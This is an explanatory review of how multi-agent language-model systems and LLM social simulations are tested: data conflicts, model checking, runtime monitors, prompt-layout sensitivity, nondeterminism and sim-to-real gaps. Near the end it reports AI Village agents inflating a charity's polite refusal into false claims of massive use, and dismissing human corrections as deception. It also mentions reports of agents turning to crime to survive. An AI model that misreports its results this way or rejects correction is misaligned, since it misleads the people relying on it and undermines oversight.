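*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Schelling's segregation model with one language-model agent among ordinary ones. Ordinary agents recognise their own group by a label. The language-model agent read a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and decided whether the neighbour shared its taste for blue or red. A statistical model checker estimated the share of contented agents at each of 60 steps, adding runs until the 95% confidence interval was at most 0.1 wide. This took only 20 runs because the share varied little between runs.

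The researchers found no difference between this population and one without a language model. But the grid held about 320 agents, so one agent's contentment changes the share of contented agents by only about 0.3 percentage points. The test could hardly have detected a mistake by the one agent using the language model unless it set off many moves by others. The 20 runs took 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. If all 320 agents had used the model one after another, the same analysis would have taken about a month.

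### Do language-model agents really have these conflicts?

Yang, Li and colleagues support their argument with figures from other researchers' benchmarks. In one benchmark, 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early, which Yang, Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of a point at which all agents wait for each other. Another 29.9% came from agents failing to agree, which the researchers attribute to agents holding conflicting states. They also attribute the 36.9% of failures classed as inter-agent misalignment in another study to stale or inconsistent information.

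These attributions are the weakest part of the argument. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, regards inter-agent misalignment as a different kind of failure, and finds that such lists largely omit conflicts over shared data because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for it. The position paper has better evidence from an experiment that changed how agents shared code. Multiple agents succeeded in 63.3% of tasks when they worked on separate copies, with a check when the copies were merged, so that they could not overwrite each other's work. Without this separation they succeeded in 55.5%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent.

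Khan also reproduced a real lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. Khan's paper defines four kinds of conflict precisely enough for a model checker:

- An agent acts on a value that another agent has changed in the meantime. For example, it books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June.
- An agent decides to use a tool, and the tool disappears before the agent calls it.
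- An agent builds on another agent's work, which the system later withdraws.
- An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

The checker found an example of each in models with at most two agents. A conflict that occurs with two agents can also occur with twenty, because the other eighteen may do nothing. However, finding no conflict with two agents does not rule one out with twenty. Khan's largest complete check covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds, with two agents, one shared value and at most three operations. With three agents and more operations, the checker covered more than 150 million states but did not finish within its ten-minute limit. It had found no violation by then, but the unchecked states could still contain one.

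Mathematical proof can establish more than exploring states can. Khan proved that a program for detecting the first kind of conflict reports it if and only if it occurs in a recorded history. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the conflict appeared in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the task. Khan had designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce such results, so these figures are not estimates of how common the conflict is in practice.

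A conflict in the record also does not always change what an agent does. Khan tested whether agents would have decided differently with the newer value, and found that some roles never did and others always did, with the rest in between. *CoAgent* (2026) makes use of this by letting the language model judge whether a change matters. If another agent has only added a line to a log file, the first agent can carry on without redoing its work. This saves effort, but makes safety depend on the model's judgement as well as on the rules for sharing data.

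Preventing conflicts costs less than many people assume. One method locks the data while an agent thinks. In Khan's tests, this multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another method lets agents work without locks and rejects a result if the data behind it has changed. It used about 8% more tokens on one task and had no clear effect on cost elsewhere.

### Checking the run as it happens

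Runtime verification checks the actual run against rules. To prevent lost updates, for instance, a monitor can give the file a version number and refuse any write based on an old version:

1. A and B both read version 1.
2. A writes its edit, and the file becomes version 2.
3. B tries to write an edit based on version 1. The monitor refuses, and B has to read the file again.

The monitor does not need a model of how the agents think. It checks only the run in progress, so it cannot warn of a deadlock that would occur if events happened in a different order. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* recommends combining testing with monitoring for agents that learn, because formal verification does not scale well to them. One monitoring tool it lists controls the dialogue between software agents and people who allocate hospital beds.

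*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined model checking with a runtime monitor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coordination plans for 48 tasks, specifying who may send which messages and when each agent takes or releases a lock. A model checker then searched each plan for deadlocks and similar faults. If it found a counterexample, Claude used it to repair the plan. Thirty plans passed the first check, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. The largest plan had 7.7 million states, yet every final check took less than a minute.

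Many of the faults would be easy to miss in ordinary tests. In several plans, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. If a tool failed and another agent had to send its result again, the coordinating agent had already stopped and could not receive it.

The researchers then had agents using GPT-5 mini carry out the tasks under four arrangements, with 432 runs each. The table counts deadlocks together with livelocks, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

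| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Checked plan, monitor rejects undeclared messages and locks | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Checked plan in the instructions, no such monitor | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| A mediator handles all messages and locks | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Shared chat room, no plan | 32.6% | 29.3% |

The checked plans cannot deadlock within the limits of the model, but the agents did not always follow them. The monitor checked whether a message or lock was allowed at all, but not whether the agent used it at the right point in the plan. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the first row to steps taken out of order, and suggest tracking each agent's place in the plan. The mediator, which imposed stricter control, had the fewest deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, and more than half of its runs left some objective unmet.

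Checking the plan reduced deadlocks and livelocks even with the same monitor, from 31.1% to 14.1% in a separate comparison on 15 tasks.

### When the data is safe but the timing still hurts

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) tests whether agents respond correctly to information that arrives while they are working. A main agent gives parts of a task to subagents, which work in separate copies of the files and report back. In one condition, the main agent receives all the reports together once the subagents have finished. In the other, it keeps working and receives them one at a time. A controller decides when to release each report. For example, it releases an outdated offer after the main agent has saved a newer agreement.

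All nine agents tested did worse when reports arrived asynchronously. Their success rate averaged 26.0%, compared with 29.7% when reports arrived in a batch, and the individual drops ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points. Each agent attempted 200 tasks three times in each condition. The smallest drops could be due to chance, but nine results in the same direction would be unlikely if timing made no difference. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens when reports arrived asynchronously.

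The researchers separately scored how well agents handled the critical report, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1. Scripted solutions that knew the requirements scored at least 96, so the tasks were solvable. Average scores were lowest when a report arrived twice (8.6) and when a subagent failed (12.2), partly because an agent scored zero if it ended the run before the report arrived. In one such run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held a required file, and the shutdown cancelled the delivery.

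Telling agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised the scores of the three agents tested by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Better rules for sharing data might not help much either, since the subagents already worked in separate copies. In one example, a subagent correctly reports that its tests have passed, another subagent then changes the code, and the main agent has to realise that the report no longer applies. The controller was designed to choose awkward moments, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary use.

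### What a passed check guarantees

A model checker can cover a language model's decisions without predicting them. If a reviewer may either approve a document or ask for changes, the checker explores both possibilities. A passed check holds whichever option the language model chooses, provided that the plan lists every action the language model can take. It does not guarantee that the choice will be sensible or that the work will end. Xia and colleagues deliberately did not require the work to end, because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting a document.

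The order of events can also still affect the result when shared data is protected. The strongest standard from database theory, serialisability, requires the result to match what the agents could have produced by working one after another in some order, but it does not specify which order. In the group discussions where a small model's approval rate depended heavily on the order of speakers, the agents already spoke strictly one after another, so serialisability would permit any of those results.

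Social patterns are even harder to check. In the naming game, an exhaustive check that allowed either letter at every turn would show that a population can settle on Q or M. It would not show that Llama 3 populations always settled on M, because that outcome depends on how the model tends to choose. Statistical model checking could show this, but only if a tester thought to measure which letter wins.

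Even a specification that looks complete can miss an unwanted pattern. Dixon and colleagues point out that a swarm of four robots could split into two pairs that drift apart for ever. Each robot would still have a neighbour, so the swarm would pass the check.

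## Do the results survive small changes to the simulation?

When Antuña and colleagues checked a robot program in a slightly different model from Dixon and colleagues' model, a case that had failed now passed. Simulations of language-model agents involve many more choices of this kind, and their results can vary for three reasons:

- Random draws differ from run to run. They decide which agents meet, for instance, or which word a model picks when two are about equally likely.
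- Presentation is how the programmer words the same facts for an agent, such as in a paragraph or in a list.
- Design covers what the simulated system contains, including the length of the agents' memory, the network and the activation schedule.

Extra runs average out only the random draws. If every run words the agents' instructions the same way, even a thousand runs may give a precise answer that a different wording would overturn.

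### One persona in three layouts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents with the same model and persona play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing simultaneously. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its opponent got 0. The persona described a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. They wrote this persona in three layouts (a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table) and ran each layout 30 times.

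With the paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time, compared to 23.0% with the list. The table below gives the change in cooperation compared with the paragraph, in percentage points.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The table differs from the list only in adding a label, such as "Goal", beside each of the same four phrases. Yet GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost as often with the table as with the paragraph, so the phrases alone cannot explain the drop in cooperation with the list.

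If the simulator cannot read an agent's answer, it prompts the agent once more and counts a second unreadable answer as a defection. A layout that led a model to answer in the wrong format would therefore look like one that made it less cooperative, so readers need to know how often this happened.

Other changes in presentation had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 points. Changing how the simulator presented the history of earlier rounds shifted it by at most 6.2 points and had no significant effect on the other three models.

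### Does interaction amplify the difference?

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one copies the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat). Let S_fixed be the size of the change in cooperation when the layout changes, averaged over these four opponents, and S_LLM the size of the change when two language-model agents play each other. The measure of amplification is

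A = S_LLM − S_fixed

For GPT-5.2, switching from paragraph to list gives A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481, so the effect was much larger when two agents interacted. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude (A = 0.462) and Gemini (0.287), but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek (−0.088).

One agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect, so two agents can reduce each other's cooperation. But part of the gap may come from the measure. In the two-agent game, both players get the new layout. The average over fixed opponents also includes the program that always defects, and an agent playing for points should defect against that program whatever its layout. Using only the results against tit-for-tat would give a closer comparison.

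The sign of A also depends on the layout, so whether interaction amplifies sensitivity to presentation does too, at least for GPT-5.2 and Claude. For paragraph against table, GPT-5.2 has S_fixed = 0.589 and S_LLM = 0.012, so A is about −0.58. A tester who used only the four programs would conclude that the table disturbs GPT-5.2 about twice as much as the list does. But when two GPT-5.2 agents interact, the table has almost no effect, while the list greatly reduces cooperation. Claude shows the same reversal.

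### A hundred agents on a social network

In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI spent 15 rounds on a social network. Each agent had a set probability of being active in each round. Active agents read up to five recent posts from their neighbours, then posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent.

Ye and colleagues measured the share of reposts and replies that went to agents with the same opinion. They also calculated assortativity, which corrects this share for chance:

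r = (actual share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If 40% of interactions stay within a group and chance alone would give 25%, then r = 0.15/0.75 = 0.2.

Raising an agent's probability of being active from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity by 0.068 to 0.108 and the same-opinion share by 3.2 to 7.0 percentage points in all four model families. Grilo and Correia varied a similar probability in their grids of cooperators and defectors. Here, though, the change also raises the number of turns per run from about 450 to 750, which gives agents more posts to choose from. The setting matters, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of the volume of activity.

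Extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four changed both measures in every family except GPT-5.2, and showing ten posts instead of five had little effect. In GPT-5.2, rewriting the personas from lists into prose mattered more than changing the memory, the number of posts or the activation probability. It lowered assortativity by 0.194, nearly three times the effect of the activation probability.

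Ye and colleagues traced this drop to a change in whom the agents addressed. In matched turns, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The second figure overstates the difference because it counts a turn as a disagreement if the agent had no target in either run. Two runs with identical personas would probably also differ somewhat. The increase of 5.15 percentage points in interactions across opinion groups is better evidence for their explanation.

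### What an audit asks for

Ye and colleagues turn these lessons into an audit card with five steps:

1. State the claim and what has to stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a given tolerance.
2. List the choices of presentation and design that might matter, and decide for each whether it has a counterpart in the thing being modelled.
3. Fix the variants, the models, the number of runs and the tolerance before looking at any results.
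4. Report how much each change affected the outcome, and how uncertain that is.
5. Give a verdict.

A claim is robust if it holds in all the variants and the audit was broad and precise enough. It is limited in scope if it holds under only some of the conditions that correspond to something in reality, and implementation-sensitive if it depends on simulation choices that don't. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

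The third step stops researchers from choosing a tolerance that saves their claim. Ye and colleagues' own audit shows why this matters. They judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive, but reached no verdict on the claim that the social network produces echo chambers, because they had no criterion for how much assortativity makes an echo chamber.

### What a description has to include

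Other researchers can vary a simulation only if they can rebuild it. Modellers have long described agent-based models with a standard template called ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"). *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) adds five blocks to it for language-model agents.

| Block | What authors record |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | What agents remember and retrieve, what they can do, and whom they can message |
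| Identity | Each persona word for word, and whether it changes |
| Inference configuration | The exact model and settings, and whether calls go out one after another or at once |
| Behavioural submodel | The activation schedule, the full prompt, and what happens when the program cannot read an answer |
| Validation | The number of runs, the variation between them, and tests of other wordings |

The schedule entry covers the length of a time step, which agents act when, their order within a step, and whether they act simultaneously, sequentially or asynchronously. Authors must also report how often the program failed to read an answer, which would answer the question about defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

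Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully specified its main model call. The papers left 77% of the details about building prompts and reading answers at least partly unspecified. They described timing much better, including the schedule and how one step feeds into the next, but 93% did not report how often the program failed to read an answer. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

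To see whether such gaps matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt Ashery and colleagues' naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed one detail at a time, with 20 runs per version. Under the original instructions, the model predicts a player's choice as an outside observer, and 7 of 20 runs settled on M. When the instructions addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 settled on M, about three times as fast. The original paper mentions the observer, but a reader rebuilding the game could easily miss it.

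Single-agent tests with made-up memories predicted the wrong outcome. After two mismatches in a row, agents addressed as players favoured Q. But agents with empty memories chose M 59% of the time, and since these populations settled within about five rounds, that early preference may have decided the outcome in favour of M.

Another version replaced random activation with uniform activation, in which every agent played exactly once per round. Axtell compared the same two schedules. The share of runs that settled on M rose from 35% to 55%, but with 20 runs per schedule, the 95% intervals are 18–57% and 34–74%, so the schedule may have a large effect or none.

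### Why a fixed seed does not repeat a run

A seed is the starting value of a program's random number generator. The same seed normally gives the same run in a model with hand-written rules, but in a language-model simulation it fixes only some of the random draws. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), for example, the seed determines which personas the agents get and which agents are active at each step.

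The model's answers can still vary, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the likeliest next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this happens:

1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers.
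3. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
4. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one wins, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, they got the same answer every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) offers a similar fix for people who run open models on their own machines. Without such a fix, *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes, identical answers require processing one request at a time. If asynchronous agents share a server without one, the timing of one agent's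 request can change the batch size, and with it another agent's answer.

Users of commercial models usually cannot control any of this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of answers generated by OpenAI's models with fixed seeds differed only rarely and at few positions. But rare differences add up in a population. If 1% of answers differ from one run to the next, a run with 200 answers has an 87% chance of containing at least one answer that differs.

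In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how one different word can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of events. They also list causes outside the model, such as web pages that change and requests that time out.

A tester can record every answer and replay the run exactly, which helps find the cause of a failure. But after any change to the simulation, the agents soon face situations with no recorded answer. Seeds can still give two versions the same personas and network, as Ye and colleagues did, but the tester has to run each version many times.

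### When the model disappears

Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulation written for Gemini 3.7 Flash will therefore still run without an error, but on a different model. Google has also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who have used them before, so a new team may be unable to repeat the Gemini part of Ye and colleagues' experiments.

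Riedl's main number-guessing experiment used GPT-4.1, and El and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for their asynchronous opinion groups. OpenAI plans to shut down both models on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI offers a code called a system fingerprint that helps users notice such changes, but none of the 28 papers in Downes and colleagues' review recorded one.

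Once a model is no longer available, nobody can test whether an old result would have held with a differently worded prompt. Switching to a successor model changes the experiment's design, so a different result would not show that the original was wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating their main experiment with an open model and keeping a copy of its files.

### Savings that remove the effect

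Robustness tests need many more model calls, so testers look for ways to save them. Xie and colleagues' shortcut, which lets distant agents run ahead, still calls the model for every agent. TopoSim, a program that Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, developed for simulated social networks, skips many of these calls:

1. In each round, it describes every agent by its position in the network, its current opinion, its resistance to changing that opinion, and the opinions that reach it from its neighbours.
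2. It groups agents that are similar in all four respects.
3. It calls the model for one representative of each group and gives the resulting opinion to all members.

This saved between 43% and 93% of the tokens. Xu and colleagues argue that the error is bounded. They scale the distance d between two agents' descriptions so that members of a group are never more than 1 apart. They then assume that similar agents adopt each opinion with similar probabilities, which differ by at most ω(d), where ω(0) = 0 and ω never decreases as d grows. So no member's probabilities differ from the representative's by more than ω(1). Smaller groups give a tighter bound but save fewer calls.

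The assumption has some support. In a full simulation of 500 agents, with a separate call for each, opinions had a standard deviation of less than half a step on the opinion scale within over 80% of the groups that TopoSim would have formed. In most comparisons, TopoSim's polarisation, disagreement and clustering were also within about 0.1 of the full simulation's. It would help to know how much two full simulations differ from each other.

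The bound covers a single round, but errors may build up over many rounds. When Xu and colleagues compared their simulation with real discussions on the Chinese platform Weibo, the version that only grouped agents drifted from the observed opinions later on.

A more serious problem for testers is that the bound covers each agent separately. Suppose two identical agents each choose one of two servers at random. Their probabilities are the same, so sharing a call between them adds no error by this measure. But they would pick different servers half the time with separate calls, and with one shared call they always pick the same server, so a tester would see constant collisions caused by TopoSim. If 20 such agents shared a call, they would all choose the same server in every run, which would happen only about once in 524,000 runs with separate calls.

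Sharing calls is therefore much better suited to studying average opinion in a large population than to studying deadlock or herding. It also makes the members of a group decide at the same moment, which removes any asynchrony between them. Before relying on it, a tester should run a small population with and without shared calls, then compare the average outcomes and how much the outcomes vary between runs.

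### How many runs and variants are enough?

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the effect. Suppose an outcome occurs in a share p of runs in one version and a share q in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. The change of schedule in the naming game, from 35% to 55%, would take about 93 runs per version. A difference of 10 points, from 35% to 45%, would take about 373.

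These are numbers of runs, because agents in the same run influence each other. If the 24 agents in a run always end on a single shared letter, each run provides one observation of the final letter, not 24. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, accordingly treats the run as the unit of analysis and uses 30 runs per condition.

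Many experiments use far fewer runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses three per condition, and *Social Networks of LLM Agents* mostly uses five. If three runs all end the same way, a different ending could still occur in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. With five runs, the figure is 45%. A few runs can be enough to compare averages if runs vary little, but three are a poor basis for judging how much they vary.

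Each version of the simulation needs its own set of runs, which multiplies the number of model calls. Downes and colleagues' eight versions took about 32,000 calls with 20 runs each, and would take about 150,000 with 93 runs each. Testing every combination of six two-way choices would require 64 versions and, at 93 runs each, about 1.2 million calls. Changing one choice at a time takes fewer calls but misses effects that appear only when several choices change together.

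A tester who needs only an overall answer can draw a new combination of wordings and settings at random for each run. If the claim holds in all of 59 such runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail in at most about 5% of runs drawn the same way. This method covers many more combinations for the same money, but it doesn't show which choice causes a failure.

Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. A first exploration should at least vary the prompt, the seed and the model. Claims about why something happens should also survive plausible alternative designs, and claims that will guide policy need wider coverage and greater precision.

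### When the sensitivity is itself a finding

A developer might reply that sensitivity to wording isn't a flaw in the simulation, because GPT-5.2 agents do cooperate less when their persona is written as a list. If a company deploys agents with that list, 23% is the relevant figure, and the simulation has revealed a real weakness.

That is a good reply for choices that are also part of the deployed system. Ye and colleagues simulate people, who have no persona layout, so they treat the layout as irrelevant. When testing AI agents, the layout is part of the product. The claim about stable cooperation would then be limited in scope rather than implementation-sensitive, because it holds when the persona is written as a paragraph or a table but fails when it is written as a list.

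The reply does not apply to choices that exist only in the simulator, such as counting unreadable answers as defections or sharing one call among 20 agents. The activation schedule can be one of these choices, or it can describe the times and rates at which deployed agents act, but only if somebody has measured those times and rates.

The developer also has to know which wording the agents will have, but companies revise their instructions, and nobody controls every agent's instructions in a market where many companies' agents meet. The useful result is therefore the whole range, from 23% to 98%, together with the wordings that lead to each end. The range may still be incomplete, because Ye and colleagues always gave both players the same layout. An agent given a list might exploit one given a paragraph, or the agent given the paragraph might persuade the other to cooperate.

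## Do the results carry over to deployed systems?

Even if a company tests its agents with every wording it uses, it learns only how they behave in a simulator. What the results imply for deployment depends partly on whether the language models in the simulation represent people or AI agents. They represented people in Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, where 100 agents held fixed opinions on regulating AI. Hasan and BusiReddyGari instead had models compete for forks to see whether AI agents would deadlock.

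These two uses are easy to confuse because one experiment can serve both. If the naming game is a model of how people agree on names, a critic can object that language models are not people. That objection doesn't apply if the game is a test of AI agents, because the agents are then what the tester wants to know about. But the tester still has to model the agents' environment, their users, the other agents they will meet, and how long they will run.

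### Why a matching pattern proves little

Modellers often check a simulation by comparing its collective pattern with a real one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A model that reproduces the real pattern therefore offers only a possible explanation. They also cite a 2007 complaint by Windrum and colleagues that modellers often assumed whatever rules made sense to them.

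Suppose a warehouse's logs show about 50 of its 100 robots at each of two loading docks. Two simulations reproduce this average. In one, each robot chooses a dock by coin toss. In the other, robots occasionally compare the docks and move to the emptier one. Now suppose 20 robots break down at dock A and stay there. In the first simulation, the other 80 split evenly, which puts 60 robots at A and 40 at B. In the second, only 30 of the 80 go to A, so each dock still has 50. A tester who had matched only the average would not know which forecast to trust. Also matching how much the logged numbers vary would help, because the number at each dock has a standard deviation of 5 when robots toss coins and stays closer to 50 when they compare docks.

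This problem is smaller when the tester runs the actual AI models instead of inventing rules for how the agents behave. It remains for the parts of the simulation that the tester still invents, such as the delays and the rule for handling conflicts. A simulated collision may match one in the logs because the delays are right, or because the delays are wrong and the conflict rule happens to compensate for the error.

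### How researchers check simulations of people

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language-model agents simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether people or another language model found the behaviour believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. About half made some objective comparison with outside data. Most reported a single run. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are a little uncertain.

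Even the objective checks often measured the wrong thing. Finding that simulated posts read like real ones does little to validate a simulation of how a feed algorithm changes what people share. Cost partly explains the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100,000 calls to GPT-4.1 cost $100 at June 2025 prices. A sweep of 1,000 such runs would cost $100,000, although their paper gives half a million.

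*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's most common guesses were the same as people's (33, 50 and 66), but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people did.

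Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulations, 14 of which compared the agents with people. All 14 compared averages, but only nine looked at how much behaviour varied. Seven of the nine found less variation among the agents than among people, and none claimed that the variation matched.

Threshold models, which Mark Granovetter described in 1978, show why a correct average may not be enough. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. The average threshold is 49.5, but if everyone had a threshold of 50 instead, nobody would start.

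For tests of AI agents, the average persona matters only if the deployed population will be more varied than the simulated one. A company that deploys a thousand copies of one model will have a uniform population, and the tester wants to see the effects of that uniformity. A market where many companies' agents meet will have a more varied population, so the average persona can matter there. Believability is irrelevant to tests of AI agents, but single runs and badly chosen comparisons harm these tests as much as they harm simulations of people.

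### What is still simulated when the agents are real

*The environment.* *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between a simulator and the world into four parts, which robotics researchers have long studied. The robots that share a charging station could run into all of them:

- Observations: the real notice board may be out of date or impossible to read.
- Actions: a claim on the slot may time out, so the robot does not know whether it succeeded.
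- Transitions, meaning how the world changes: a cleaner may unplug the charger.
- Rewards: the tester may count charged robots when the company cares about late deliveries.

Testers of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such models with 451 people playing the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding as often as 77.8% of the time. These simulated customers were more polite than people, gave more of their details at the start, and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more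 realistic customers.

The people were acting out instructions, so real customers may differ even more from simulated ones. The error can grow when a result depends on several conversations. If a delivery requires five successful conversations, and each succeeds or fails independently, it would succeed in about 29% of cases based on the simulated figure and about 10% based on the human figure. The objections to simulated people therefore also apply to tests of AI agents that use simulated users. In Bansal and colleagues' market, for instance, real assistants acted for invented customers.

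*The other agents.* A tester who fills ten places from four models can choose among 286 mixes, before assigning roles. Emergence World tried only one mixed town, where Grok agents behaved very differently from those in an all-Grok town. In an open market, the tester may not know which models the other companies use.

The makers of Emergence World compare ordinary tests to exams, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. They prefer runs that last for weeks and include live news and weather. Longer runs catch more failures. For example, if a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day, it will appear in only 1.5% of 15-day runs but 31% of year-long deployments. The benefit of live feeds is more doubtful, because they make a run impossible to repeat and don't make the town's users or rules more realistic.

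### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, avoids several of these gaps by giving agents real computers, email accounts and access to the outside world. It began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, compares it to a field site.

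Memory is another recurring source of stale information. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. Agents are more likely to keep their conclusions than the doubts attached to them. A short simulation would probably miss this problem because the agents would rarely need to summarise anything.

In a project on global poverty, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automatic refusal. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, the agents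 treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

Kozobarich argues that many such failures arise only when agents work together. This is plausible because each agent reads and builds on what the others have written. However, nobody gave the same projects to a single agent for comparison, and one agent could also inflate a claim by rereading its own summaries. The organisers set many of the goals and sometimes intervene, for example by sending automatic reminders to idle agents. The Village shows that these failures occur with real tools over long periods, but not how often.

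### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. Each agent wakes on its own timer, downloads a checklist from the site, reads some of the feed, and may post or comment. The agents therefore form a large asynchronous population that acts on local information outside any simulator.

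In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days of a social platform for AI agents. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. When one agent responded to another, the second responded back 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

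Park and colleagues' simulated town had led people to expect more, because its agents formed relationships and organised events together. But Zerhoudi and colleagues note that simulations of this kind give agents goals, memory and a social setting, whereas Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between sessions and no goals of their own. The contrast therefore shows that results from one kind of agent can be a poor guide to another, even when both use language models. It does not show that the town's results were wrong for its own agents.

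Other researchers found more social behaviour on the same site. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that the agents responded to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the communities with enough posts to analyse covered nearly every topic. Both findings can be true, since a community may have its own style of writing without sticking to a subject. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the activity is social or only an "as-if performance".

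Moltbook also illustrates the validation problem. According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), earlier studies found the same uneven distribution of activity and popularity there as in human communities, with a few participants or posts accounting for most of it. Automated spam and a shared checklist contributed to the activity on Moltbook. A simulation could therefore reproduce the uneven distribution without reproducing its causes.

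### Were the agents acting by themselves?

Moltbook became famous for agents that seemed to found a religion and declare war on humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out whether people were behind such posts by measuring how regularly each agent posted:

V = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts on a fixed timer has a V near 0. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counted 15.3% as autonomous (V below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (V above 1). None of the six viral episodes that Li traced clearly began with an autonomous agent.

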